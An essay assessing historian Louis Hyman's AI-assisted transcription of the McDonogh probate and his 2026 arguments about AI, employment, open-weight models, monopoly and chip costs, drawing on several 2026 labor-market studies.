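Hyman's best example of his method is in *Cheap Code*, a post on the newsletter. John McDonogh, a landlord and enslaver in New Orleans, died in 1850, and his probate, the legal record of his estate, runs to 900 handwritten pages. Hyman wanted to know how much of McDonogh's wealth was in enslaved people compared with his other property. He says he would probably never have done the work, because reading the document would have taken weeks and copying its entries into a spreadsheet would have taken research assistants months.

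He scanned the pages in about an hour. Then, for about the price of lunch, he ran the images through an OpenAI model using its API, which lets a program submit requests automatically. The model turned the handwriting into text and sorted each entry into labeled fields, such as name, value and location. Hyman asked for both a raw and a corrected transcription, the French original beside an English translation, and a guess at each place's latitude and longitude. He also told the model to look for land, buildings, enslaved people and financial assets.

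Next he showed some of the resulting files to Claude, Anthropic's AI model, and asked it to write a script that put everything into a spreadsheet. He then had it check the arithmetic. Each page of the probate records gives a running total of the estate's value, so the entries on a page should add up to the increase in the total since the previous page. Suppose the total rises from $40,000 to $43,500, but the transcribed entries add up to $9,500. The $6,000 gap might mean that the model had read a $1,200 entry as $7,200. Hyman found only minor discrepancies.

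He also tried the exercise in NotebookLM, a Google chatbot that answers questions about uploaded documents, but it gave inaccurate results that he could not reproduce. A language model asked for a total may produce a plausible number without adding anything up, whereas a script does the same sum every time. Hyman's rule is to do all counting with code on one's own computer.

The software took half an hour to write and another half hour to refine. The work included a graph of the prices put on enslaved people by age and gender. Hyman could use the spreadsheet to find individuals by name, age, occupation and location, which he calls the moral center of the project. He says he could also see how McDonogh had divided his wealth, but he does not give the percentages in the post.

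The arithmetic check is clever, but it does not test whether the model put each entry in the right category, the step that matters most for his question. If the model listed an enslaved man under buildings, every page would still add up, but the share of wealth held in people would be wrong. The totals cannot catch a mistaken name or age either. Hand-checking a random sample would help. If a historian compared 300 randomly chosen entries with the original pages and found none in the wrong category, they could reasonably conclude, with about 95% confidence, that fewer than 1% of all entries were miscategorized.

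Hyman describes this kind of program as "reproducible, not reusable". Anyone who runs his script on the same files should get the same answer, but the script will not work on another person's probate. When software took months to write, it had to work on many documents to be worth the effort, but historical documents vary too much for that. If a program takes an hour to write, a historian can make one for a single document.

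Only the later steps are strictly reproducible. A second transcription might differ in some words, and the company may withdraw the model. Other historians therefore need the extracted text as well as the code.

*Opportunities and Limitations of Computational History* (2026) raises the broader doubt that the most successful projects answer narrow questions, take years of groundwork and are hard to repeat on other data. Hyman accepts the narrowness but has greatly reduced the time, at least for McDonogh's probate. But that was a favorable case, with neat handwriting, a regular grid and totals to check against. Water-damaged letters would be much harder.

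Some historians object that people who let AI write their programs cannot understand the code. In *Python for Reading*, Hyman answers from his own experience with languages. He struggled with German for years, then learned enough French in six weeks to pass a graduate reading exam, though he still cannot speak it. He thinks historians can likewise learn to read code well enough to criticize it without being able to write it. This seems right for a short script like the one he used on the probate, but reading code does not help with the transcription, because no readable code explains why a language model misread a 1 as a 7.

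### Small models on one's own computer

Many historians dislike sending money or documents to large AI companies. In *On The Virtue of Small AI*, Hyman recommends open-weight models, whose trained parameters anyone can download and run. He suggests beginners use Ollama, a free program that runs such models on an ordinary computer. The documents never leave the machine, and the historian pays nothing per page, so a slow model can work through a collection for a week.

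The main limit is memory. A model with 7 billion parameters takes up 14 gigabytes if each parameter uses two bytes, or 3.5 gigabytes if the user compresses them to half a byte each. Hyman, whose own Mac has 128 gigabytes, says one with 16 gigabytes can usefully run models of 3 to 8 billion parameters, while 8 gigabytes is too little.

He also argues that small models often work better. He used to ask an expensive OpenAI model to read a document and extract the information in one step. Now he uses separate models to transcribe the page, correct the transcription, pick out the names and tidy the output. A large model then checks the results, and he spot-checks them himself. He often finds that an older model with 7 billion parameters does better than recent large ones. That is plausible for a narrow task, but he gives no scores, so other historians will have to test it on their own sources.

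Local models also suit Hyman's method because a historian can keep the exact model that transcribed a source and run it again years later, which makes the transcription easier to reproduce. His environmental argument is less certain. He says Apple's chips use power more efficiently than anything in the cloud, but a data center can spread its energy use across many users at once. In August 2026 Dan Cohen, who writes the newsletter Humane Ingenuity, found little research on how much energy specific AI tasks use.

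### What a historian can check

Guldi made a more serious objection in the same 2024 interview, saying, "I trust counting words, but not your neural network." She has spent more than a decade using computers to count words in sources such as British parliamentary debates. If her program shows that speakers changed how they talked about refugees between two wars, she can pull up the sentences behind the count for other historians to debate. She calls this a "white box" method. Nobody can follow a language model's reasoning in the same way. She added that the text used to train these models generally has no field for dates, so a model may mix up beliefs from different times.

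Guldi's objection is fairly weak against Hyman's work on the probate. Every row in his spreadsheet came from a page that another historian can look at, and ordinary code did the counting. Historians have long relied on research assistants whose reasoning they could not inspect either, so they checked samples of the work. The missing dates also matter little when a model is copying entries from a single estate. The objection is much stronger when a historian asks a model to interpret sources, for instance by judging the mood of a speech, because there may be no original figure to compare with the answer.

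Guldi has since become a regular contributor to the newsletter, and in *How AI Saved One Professor from Drudgery* (2026) she welcomes AI's help with the paperwork of teaching. Some of her doubts are also out of date. In 2024 she thought language models were very far from being able to find and study an unfamiliar document in an online archive. By November 2026 the historian Benjamin Breen was writing that they were getting good at "brute force" archival research. But in *Research taste in history* (2026), Breen thinks they still lack the judgment to choose interesting problems, the part of the work Hyman wants historians to keep.

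Cohen worries that academics who rely too heavily on AI will write about the world without engaging with it deeply. Hyman can fairly reply that without AI he would have learned nothing from the probate. Still, he had to decide what to extract before he had read most of the document. If a clerk noted that two people on different pages were mother and child, and Hyman had not asked for family ties, that note might never reach his spreadsheet. Reading 50 pages from beginning to end before writing the instructions would take a day or so and make such omissions less likely.

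## His case on AI, jobs and monopoly, 2025 to 2026

In the fall of 2025 Hyman held a friendly public debate about AI with Rama Chellappa, a Johns Hopkins engineer known for computer vision research. Hyman turned his side into an essay, *Hooray! Post-Fordism Is Finally Here!*, published in Computational History on April 29, 2026. Chellappa does not seem to have published his side, and Hyman describes him only as "far more pessimistic".

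Hyman thinks history can help answer two questions about AI: whether it will raise or lower demand for workers, and whether a few companies will control it or many people will have access to it. He is optimistic about both. His title refers to Fordism (mass production in large factories for a mass market) and to the more varied, smaller-scale production that was supposed to follow it.

### Threshers, assembly lines and office work

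A technology complements labor if it raises demand for workers, and substitutes for labor if it lowers that demand. The same machine can do both. Hyman's usual example is the mechanical thresher, which separates wheat grain from the stalks. It replaced some of the most exhausting harvest work, but it also let farmers plant more land and bring in bigger crops. Hyman says displaced farmers found better work on the railroads that carried the grain, while those who stayed on the farm turned to more valuable tasks.

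The number of Americans working on farms kept growing until about 1910, decades after threshers became common, largely because there was still new land to plant. Farm employment later fell steeply as tractors and other machines raised output faster than demand for food grew. Whether a machine creates work in its own industry therefore depends on how much more of the product people will buy.

The same is true of Hyman's other example, the assembly line. He says it cut the time needed to assemble a car from 12.5 hours to about 30 minutes. Histories of Ford usually give 93 minutes, and that figure covers only the final assembly of the chassis. To keep the same number of assemblers, Ford would have had to sell about eight times as many cars if assembly took 93 minutes, and 25 times as many if it took 30. Ford's output rose roughly tenfold between 1913 and 1923, so the usual figure supports Hyman's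 argument better than his own does. Cheaper cars also created jobs for suppliers, dealers and mechanics.

Hyman thinks people who fear automation often mistake one task for a whole job. Farmers did much more than thresh, and most jobs today also consist of many tasks, so AI can do the tedious ones and leave people more time for the rest. He expects coders to lose their jobs but thinks demand for computer scientists who can design software will probably grow. Chicago Booth Review's *Why Hasn't AI Broken the Job Market Yet?* makes a similar argument about tasks and jobs.

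But an employer can also rearrange the bundles. Suppose four clerks each spend half of a 40-hour week entering data, and AI takes over all of it. The remaining 80 hours of work could make up four half-time jobs or two full-time ones. All four clerks can stay full-time only if the company finds another 80 hours of work worth paying for. Hyman argued in *Temp* that executives make this kind of choice, and that since the 1970s they have often chosen to employ fewer permanent staff.

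Freelancers have even less protection, since many of them sell a single task. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) cites a study of one online platform where writing jobs fell by 2% and writers' monthly earnings by 5.2% within four months of ChatGPT's release. In another study, demand for freelance writing and translation dropped sharply, while demand for machine learning programming rose by 24%. In *Temp*, Hyman had suggested that displaced workers sell their skills on sites like these.

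He also argues that any tool, even the most advanced AI, is useless without a person: "It can code, but it can only code what I imagine it to code." By late 2026 this was hard to defend as a description of the technology. AI agents, which plan and carry out multi-step tasks, could often do a programmer's full day of work without help, making many decisions that nobody had imagined for them. Hyman could reply that somebody still has to decide what is worth building, which is true for now, but one person can instruct many agents, so the work may need fewer people.

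### Who is missing from the payroll

The most detailed evidence on jobs comes from the payroll company ADP. In *Canaries in the Coal Mine?*, Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen (2026) followed 3.5 to 5 million full-time employees each month at the same group of firms, up to June 2026. They ranked occupations by how much of the work a language model could help with and divided them into five groups.

They found no sign of mass job losses. Employment at these firms grew by about 6% between November 2022 and June 2026, and by about 4% in the most exposed group. But among workers aged 22 to 25, employment fell by about 11% in the two most exposed groups of occupations and grew by about 10% in the other three. Young workers' employment in the exposed jobs is therefore 19% lower than if it had kept pace with the others (1 − 0.89 ÷ 1.10), compared with 15% a year earlier. Older workers had no comparable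 gap.

Firms mostly did this by hiring fewer young people. Young workers in exposed jobs did not become more likely to leave or lose them. That may be one reason the change is so easy to miss, since companies don't send layoff notices when they hire fewer people.

The researchers also tested Hyman's distinction directly, using Anthropic data on whether people ask Claude to do a whole task or to help with it. Employment of young workers fell in occupations where people mostly handed tasks over. In a comparison that accounted for both kinds of use and total use, a one-standard-deviation increase in handing tasks over was associated with about 10 percentage points less job growth for people aged 22 to 25. A similar increase in using Claude for help was associated with 2.4 points more growth for those aged 41 to 49.

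AI may complement one worker and substitute for another in the same office. A senior lawyer who can check a contract with AI in ten minutes becomes more productive, but may no longer need the junior who used to spend an afternoon on it. Hyman says his work on the McDonogh probate took no work from research assistants, because he would not otherwise have done it. Whether most employers also use AI for work that would otherwise go undone is probably the most important question about AI and jobs.

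It is still unclear how much of the gap AI caused. Without any adjustment, employment of young workers grew about 18 points less in the most exposed fifth of occupations than in the least exposed fifth. This comparison uses a slightly different sample of firms. The difference shrinks to 9 points when the researchers adjust for the share of graduates in each occupation. When they also adjust for interest rates and remote work, it is 8 points and no longer statistically distinguishable from zero. A slump in graduate hiring for some other reason could therefore explain a good part of the gap. But AI may hurt graduates precisely because it is good at what colleges teach, in which case adjusting for the share of graduates removes some of AI's effect.

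Some of the trouble also started early, as *AI-exposed jobs deteriorated before ChatGPT* (2026) reports. Brynjolfsson and colleagues accept that exposed and less exposed jobs were already diverging during the pandemic. But in a summary of their work, *No Widespread Displacement, but the AI Employment Gap for Young Workers* (2026), they answer that exposed young workers were back to roughly their pre-pandemic position by November 2022 and have since fallen below it. They add that the gap kept widening long after interest rates peaked. They also acknowledge another weakness, that the gap is larger in the ADP data than in national surveys.

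Other research is mixed. *Will AI Replace Juniors?* (2026) lists studies that found fewer young workers or less hiring in AI-exposed occupations in the United States and Sweden, and others that found no distinct fall in junior hiring after language models arrived. Research on 110 economies found that job postings had declined in exposed occupations, but not significantly more for juniors than for seniors. Peter McCrory, Anthropic's head of economics, wrote in July 2026 that he saw no significant impact from AI on the US labor market, according to Lichtenberg (2026) in *Anthropic's head of economics just explained why Anthropic's CEO was wrong*.

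In November 2026 *1m+ missing jobs* (Irwin and Brown, 2026), from the Burning Glass Institute and RAISE US, estimated that the country had about 31.9 million white-collar jobs, 1.5 million (4.5%) fewer than its growth from 2005 to 2019 would predict. White-collar employment had fallen by about 700,000 since April 2023, while the rest of the economy added 4.4 million jobs. Here too the missing workers were people firms had never hired. The researchers name AI as only one possible cause, along with higher interest rates and the end of the pandemic hiring boom. In industries that use AI widely, the entry-level share of job postings was 3% to 8% below its recent average, while in the broader economy it hardly changed.

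Hyman can fairly say that three and a half years is a short time to judge a long-run forecast, and that total employment has held up as he would expect. His claim that displaced workers move on to better jobs is easier to challenge. *Graduating into Disruption* (2026), a Census Bureau working paper, found that among new graduates with the most AI-exposed majors, initial employment fell by 5 percentage points and earnings by 13%, partly because they went into lower-paying sectors.

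Consultants at McKinsey, Hyman's former employer, are also optimistic about the total number of jobs, but less so about how easily workers will move into new ones. In *Workforce in motion*, Ramírez, Ellingrud and colleagues (2026) think the economy could create more jobs over the next decade than automation replaces. They estimate that about 11 million workers in declining occupations (range 6 to 16 million) may have to change jobs. About 85% of the growing jobs require a credential or certificate, which a farmhand in 1870 did not need to lay track, so only one in seven of these workers could make the change with little or no retraining.

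### Pay, and a more guarded interview

Hyman says better tools generally raise pay, because a tool needs somebody to use it. But whether pay rises also depends on how hard that person is to replace. Ford's workers got raises when they had a way to pressure the company. Ford roughly doubled its basic pay to five dollars a day in 1914, when workers were quitting the new assembly line in huge numbers, and the union raises Hyman mentions came decades later.

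*The Impact of AI on the U.S. Labor Market* (Edlich and Slok, 2026), written for the investment firm Apollo, compares pay in 321 occupations from 2015 to 2025. Edlich and Slok report a 6.7% decline in real wage growth after 2023 in the occupations that used AI most, with no detectable effect on employment. The lowest-paid quarter had a 10.7% decline, and top earners had no significant change. They conclude that firms are keeping the gains from AI by holding down wages. Brynjolfsson and colleagues found the reverse in the ADP data, where the change appeared in hiring and not in base pay. The Apollo comparison also counts anything else that happened to those occupations after 2023 as an effect of AI. Neither study gives much evidence that AI has begun to raise ordinary workers' pay.

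Hyman had been more careful about this earlier in the spring. Futurity's *What can history tell us about AI?* (2026) combines separate conversations with him and Angus Burgin, a historian of ideas who studies the political economy of technology. It appeared by April 10, after the AI entrepreneur Matt Shumer alarmed many people by writing that his company no longer needed him for technical work. Hyman said that automation was putting college graduates at risk for the first time, new jobs were not assured, and wages were a political choice.

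There were already signs of trouble for graduates. The Japan Times (2025) reported that Americans with at least a bachelor's degree made up a record 25% of the unemployed in September 2025. This is partly because many more people now have degrees, and only 2.8% of graduates were unemployed. But their unemployment rate had risen by half a percentage point in a year, while the rates for people with less education had barely changed.

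In the interview Hyman leaves open whether new jobs will come, but in the essay he says that new industries will create them. The two also differ on pay. If wages are a political choice, a more productive tool does not raise them by itself. The Economic Policy Institute's *Unbalanced labor market power is what makes technology—including AI—threatening to workers* blames slow wage growth on policies that weakened workers' bargaining position. Hyman argued something similar in *Temp*. In the essay, however, he attributes the rise in inequality since about 1970 to people using computers as "glorified typewriters", and does not mention the employers and consultants he had blamed before.

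Since the essay began as one side of a debate, he may have made the optimistic case more strongly than he otherwise would have. The interview fits his historical research better, including what he found about the electronics workers in *Temp*.

### Can a few companies control AI?

Hyman thinks the fear of an AI monopoly is overstated, largely because of the open-weight models he recommends to other historians. Training a leading model takes a data center, but running the finished model (inference) takes far less computing power. Hyman adds that a user with a high-end Mac can fine-tune a large model in a few hours by training a small "adapter" for it. He expects that ordinary office work will not need a data center.

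Hyman first says that the current ChatGPT is no better than DeepSeek-V4-Pro-Max, an open-weight model from China, but then says that people who choose open models give up a few months of progress. The second claim was closer to the truth in late 2026, when the best open models still trailed the best closed ones and the leading companies were also holding back stronger models. A lag of a few months hardly matters to a historian tidying a spreadsheet, but it could matter a great deal to a bank whose attackers have the better model.

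Competition also depends on someone continuing to pay for training and give away the models. Most of the best open models come from a handful of Chinese companies, and new American chip rules in 2026 made it harder for them to get computing power. If they fell behind or stopped publishing, users could keep the old models but could not train new ones on a Mac. Hyman answers part of this problem well by arguing that nobody can recall a model that thousands of people have already downloaded, so a closed company can never charge much more than its lead over the best free model is worth.

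His history is less reliable here. He says that either competition or regulation kept any such monopoly from lasting more than a few years in the last century. But AT&T dominated American telephone service for most of that century, under regulation, until the government broke it up in 1984.

A few companies can also control a technology that nearly everyone can use. Google's search engine is free to nearly everyone, yet Google decides how it ranks the results. Hyman answers the fear that a monopolist would overcharge. Open models protect strongly against high prices, but less well against a few companies deciding what the most capable systems will do and who may use them.

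### The price of a chip

The largest open models still need chips that cost tens of thousands of dollars. Hyman expects this barrier to fall. Moore's law is the observation that the number of transistors on a chip doubles about every two years at a constant price. If the cost of a given amount of computing halves every two years, it halves five times in ten years, and what takes a $10,000 chip today will cost

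10,000 ÷ 2^5 = $312.50.

Hyman says that for graphics chips, which run most AI, the doubling takes more like 18 months. At that rate, the cost halves 6.67 times in 120 months, to about $98.

The arithmetic is correct, but the result depends heavily on the rate. If halving took four years, the same computing would still cost about $1,770 after ten years. Running a large model also takes a lot of memory, and memory prices may not fall as fast as the price of calculation. For example, if half of the $10,000 paid for memory that stayed the same price, and the rest got cheaper at Hyman's faster rate, the total by then would be about $5,050.

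Memory became more expensive in 2026 because AI data centers were buying so much of it. Hyman could reply that shortages encourage manufacturers to build factories, and that one year of high prices is weak evidence about the next ten. He also expects models to need less memory, since developers keep finding ways to shrink them. But he goes too far when he says that today's models are the largest there will ever be, and he offers no evidence for this prediction.

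Falling chip prices hurt the chips' owners. A comment under the essay, probably by Hyman, compares data centers with railroads. The rails of a railroad that went bankrupt in 1880 were still worth something to the next owner, as was the unused fiber-optic cable left over from the early internet. The chips in a failed data center lose value much faster. By Hyman's calculation, $10,000 of computing would be worth $5,000 after 18 months and $98 after ten years. A lender who accepts chips as security therefore needs to be repaid quickly. Hyman wrote two books on how lenders judge what they can safely lend against, but he does not pursue this point in the essay.

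In a footnote, Hyman proposes barring data centers from the existing electricity grid and requiring them to use carbon-free power. He thinks this would push AI companies to make nuclear, solar, wind and geothermal energy cheaper. In the meantime, the rule would probably make data-center computing more expensive.

### Laptops in place of factories

Hyman's hope for equality depends on both models and chips being cheap. A carmaker needed a factory and a mass market to pay for it, but someone with a laptop and an AI model can make software for a few hundred customers, or only for themselves, as Hyman did with the probate. He calls AI "a great equalizer" for this reason, though he doubts it will cure capitalism's other inequities. The blog (Roughly) Daily, which reprinted the end of the essay, found his message reassuring.

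He is probably right that many more people will be able to make software, but it is less certain that they can earn a living from it. If anyone can build an app in an afternoon, customers will have thousands to choose from or will build their own, and most of the profit may go to the company that runs the app store. The laptop helps most with things people make for their own use, such as Hyman's spreadsheet.

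He allows one exception to his forecast on monopoly. A "god-like" artificial general intelligence, meaning a system able to do any intellectual work at least as well as people, might let one company dominate. He does not say how likely this is. Such a system would also undermine his argument about jobs, because it would not need a person to imagine what it should do, but he does not discuss that. He also does not seem to have made any public statement about AI alignment, the problem of getting AI systems to pursue the goals people intend, or about the risk that AI could cause a catastrophe.
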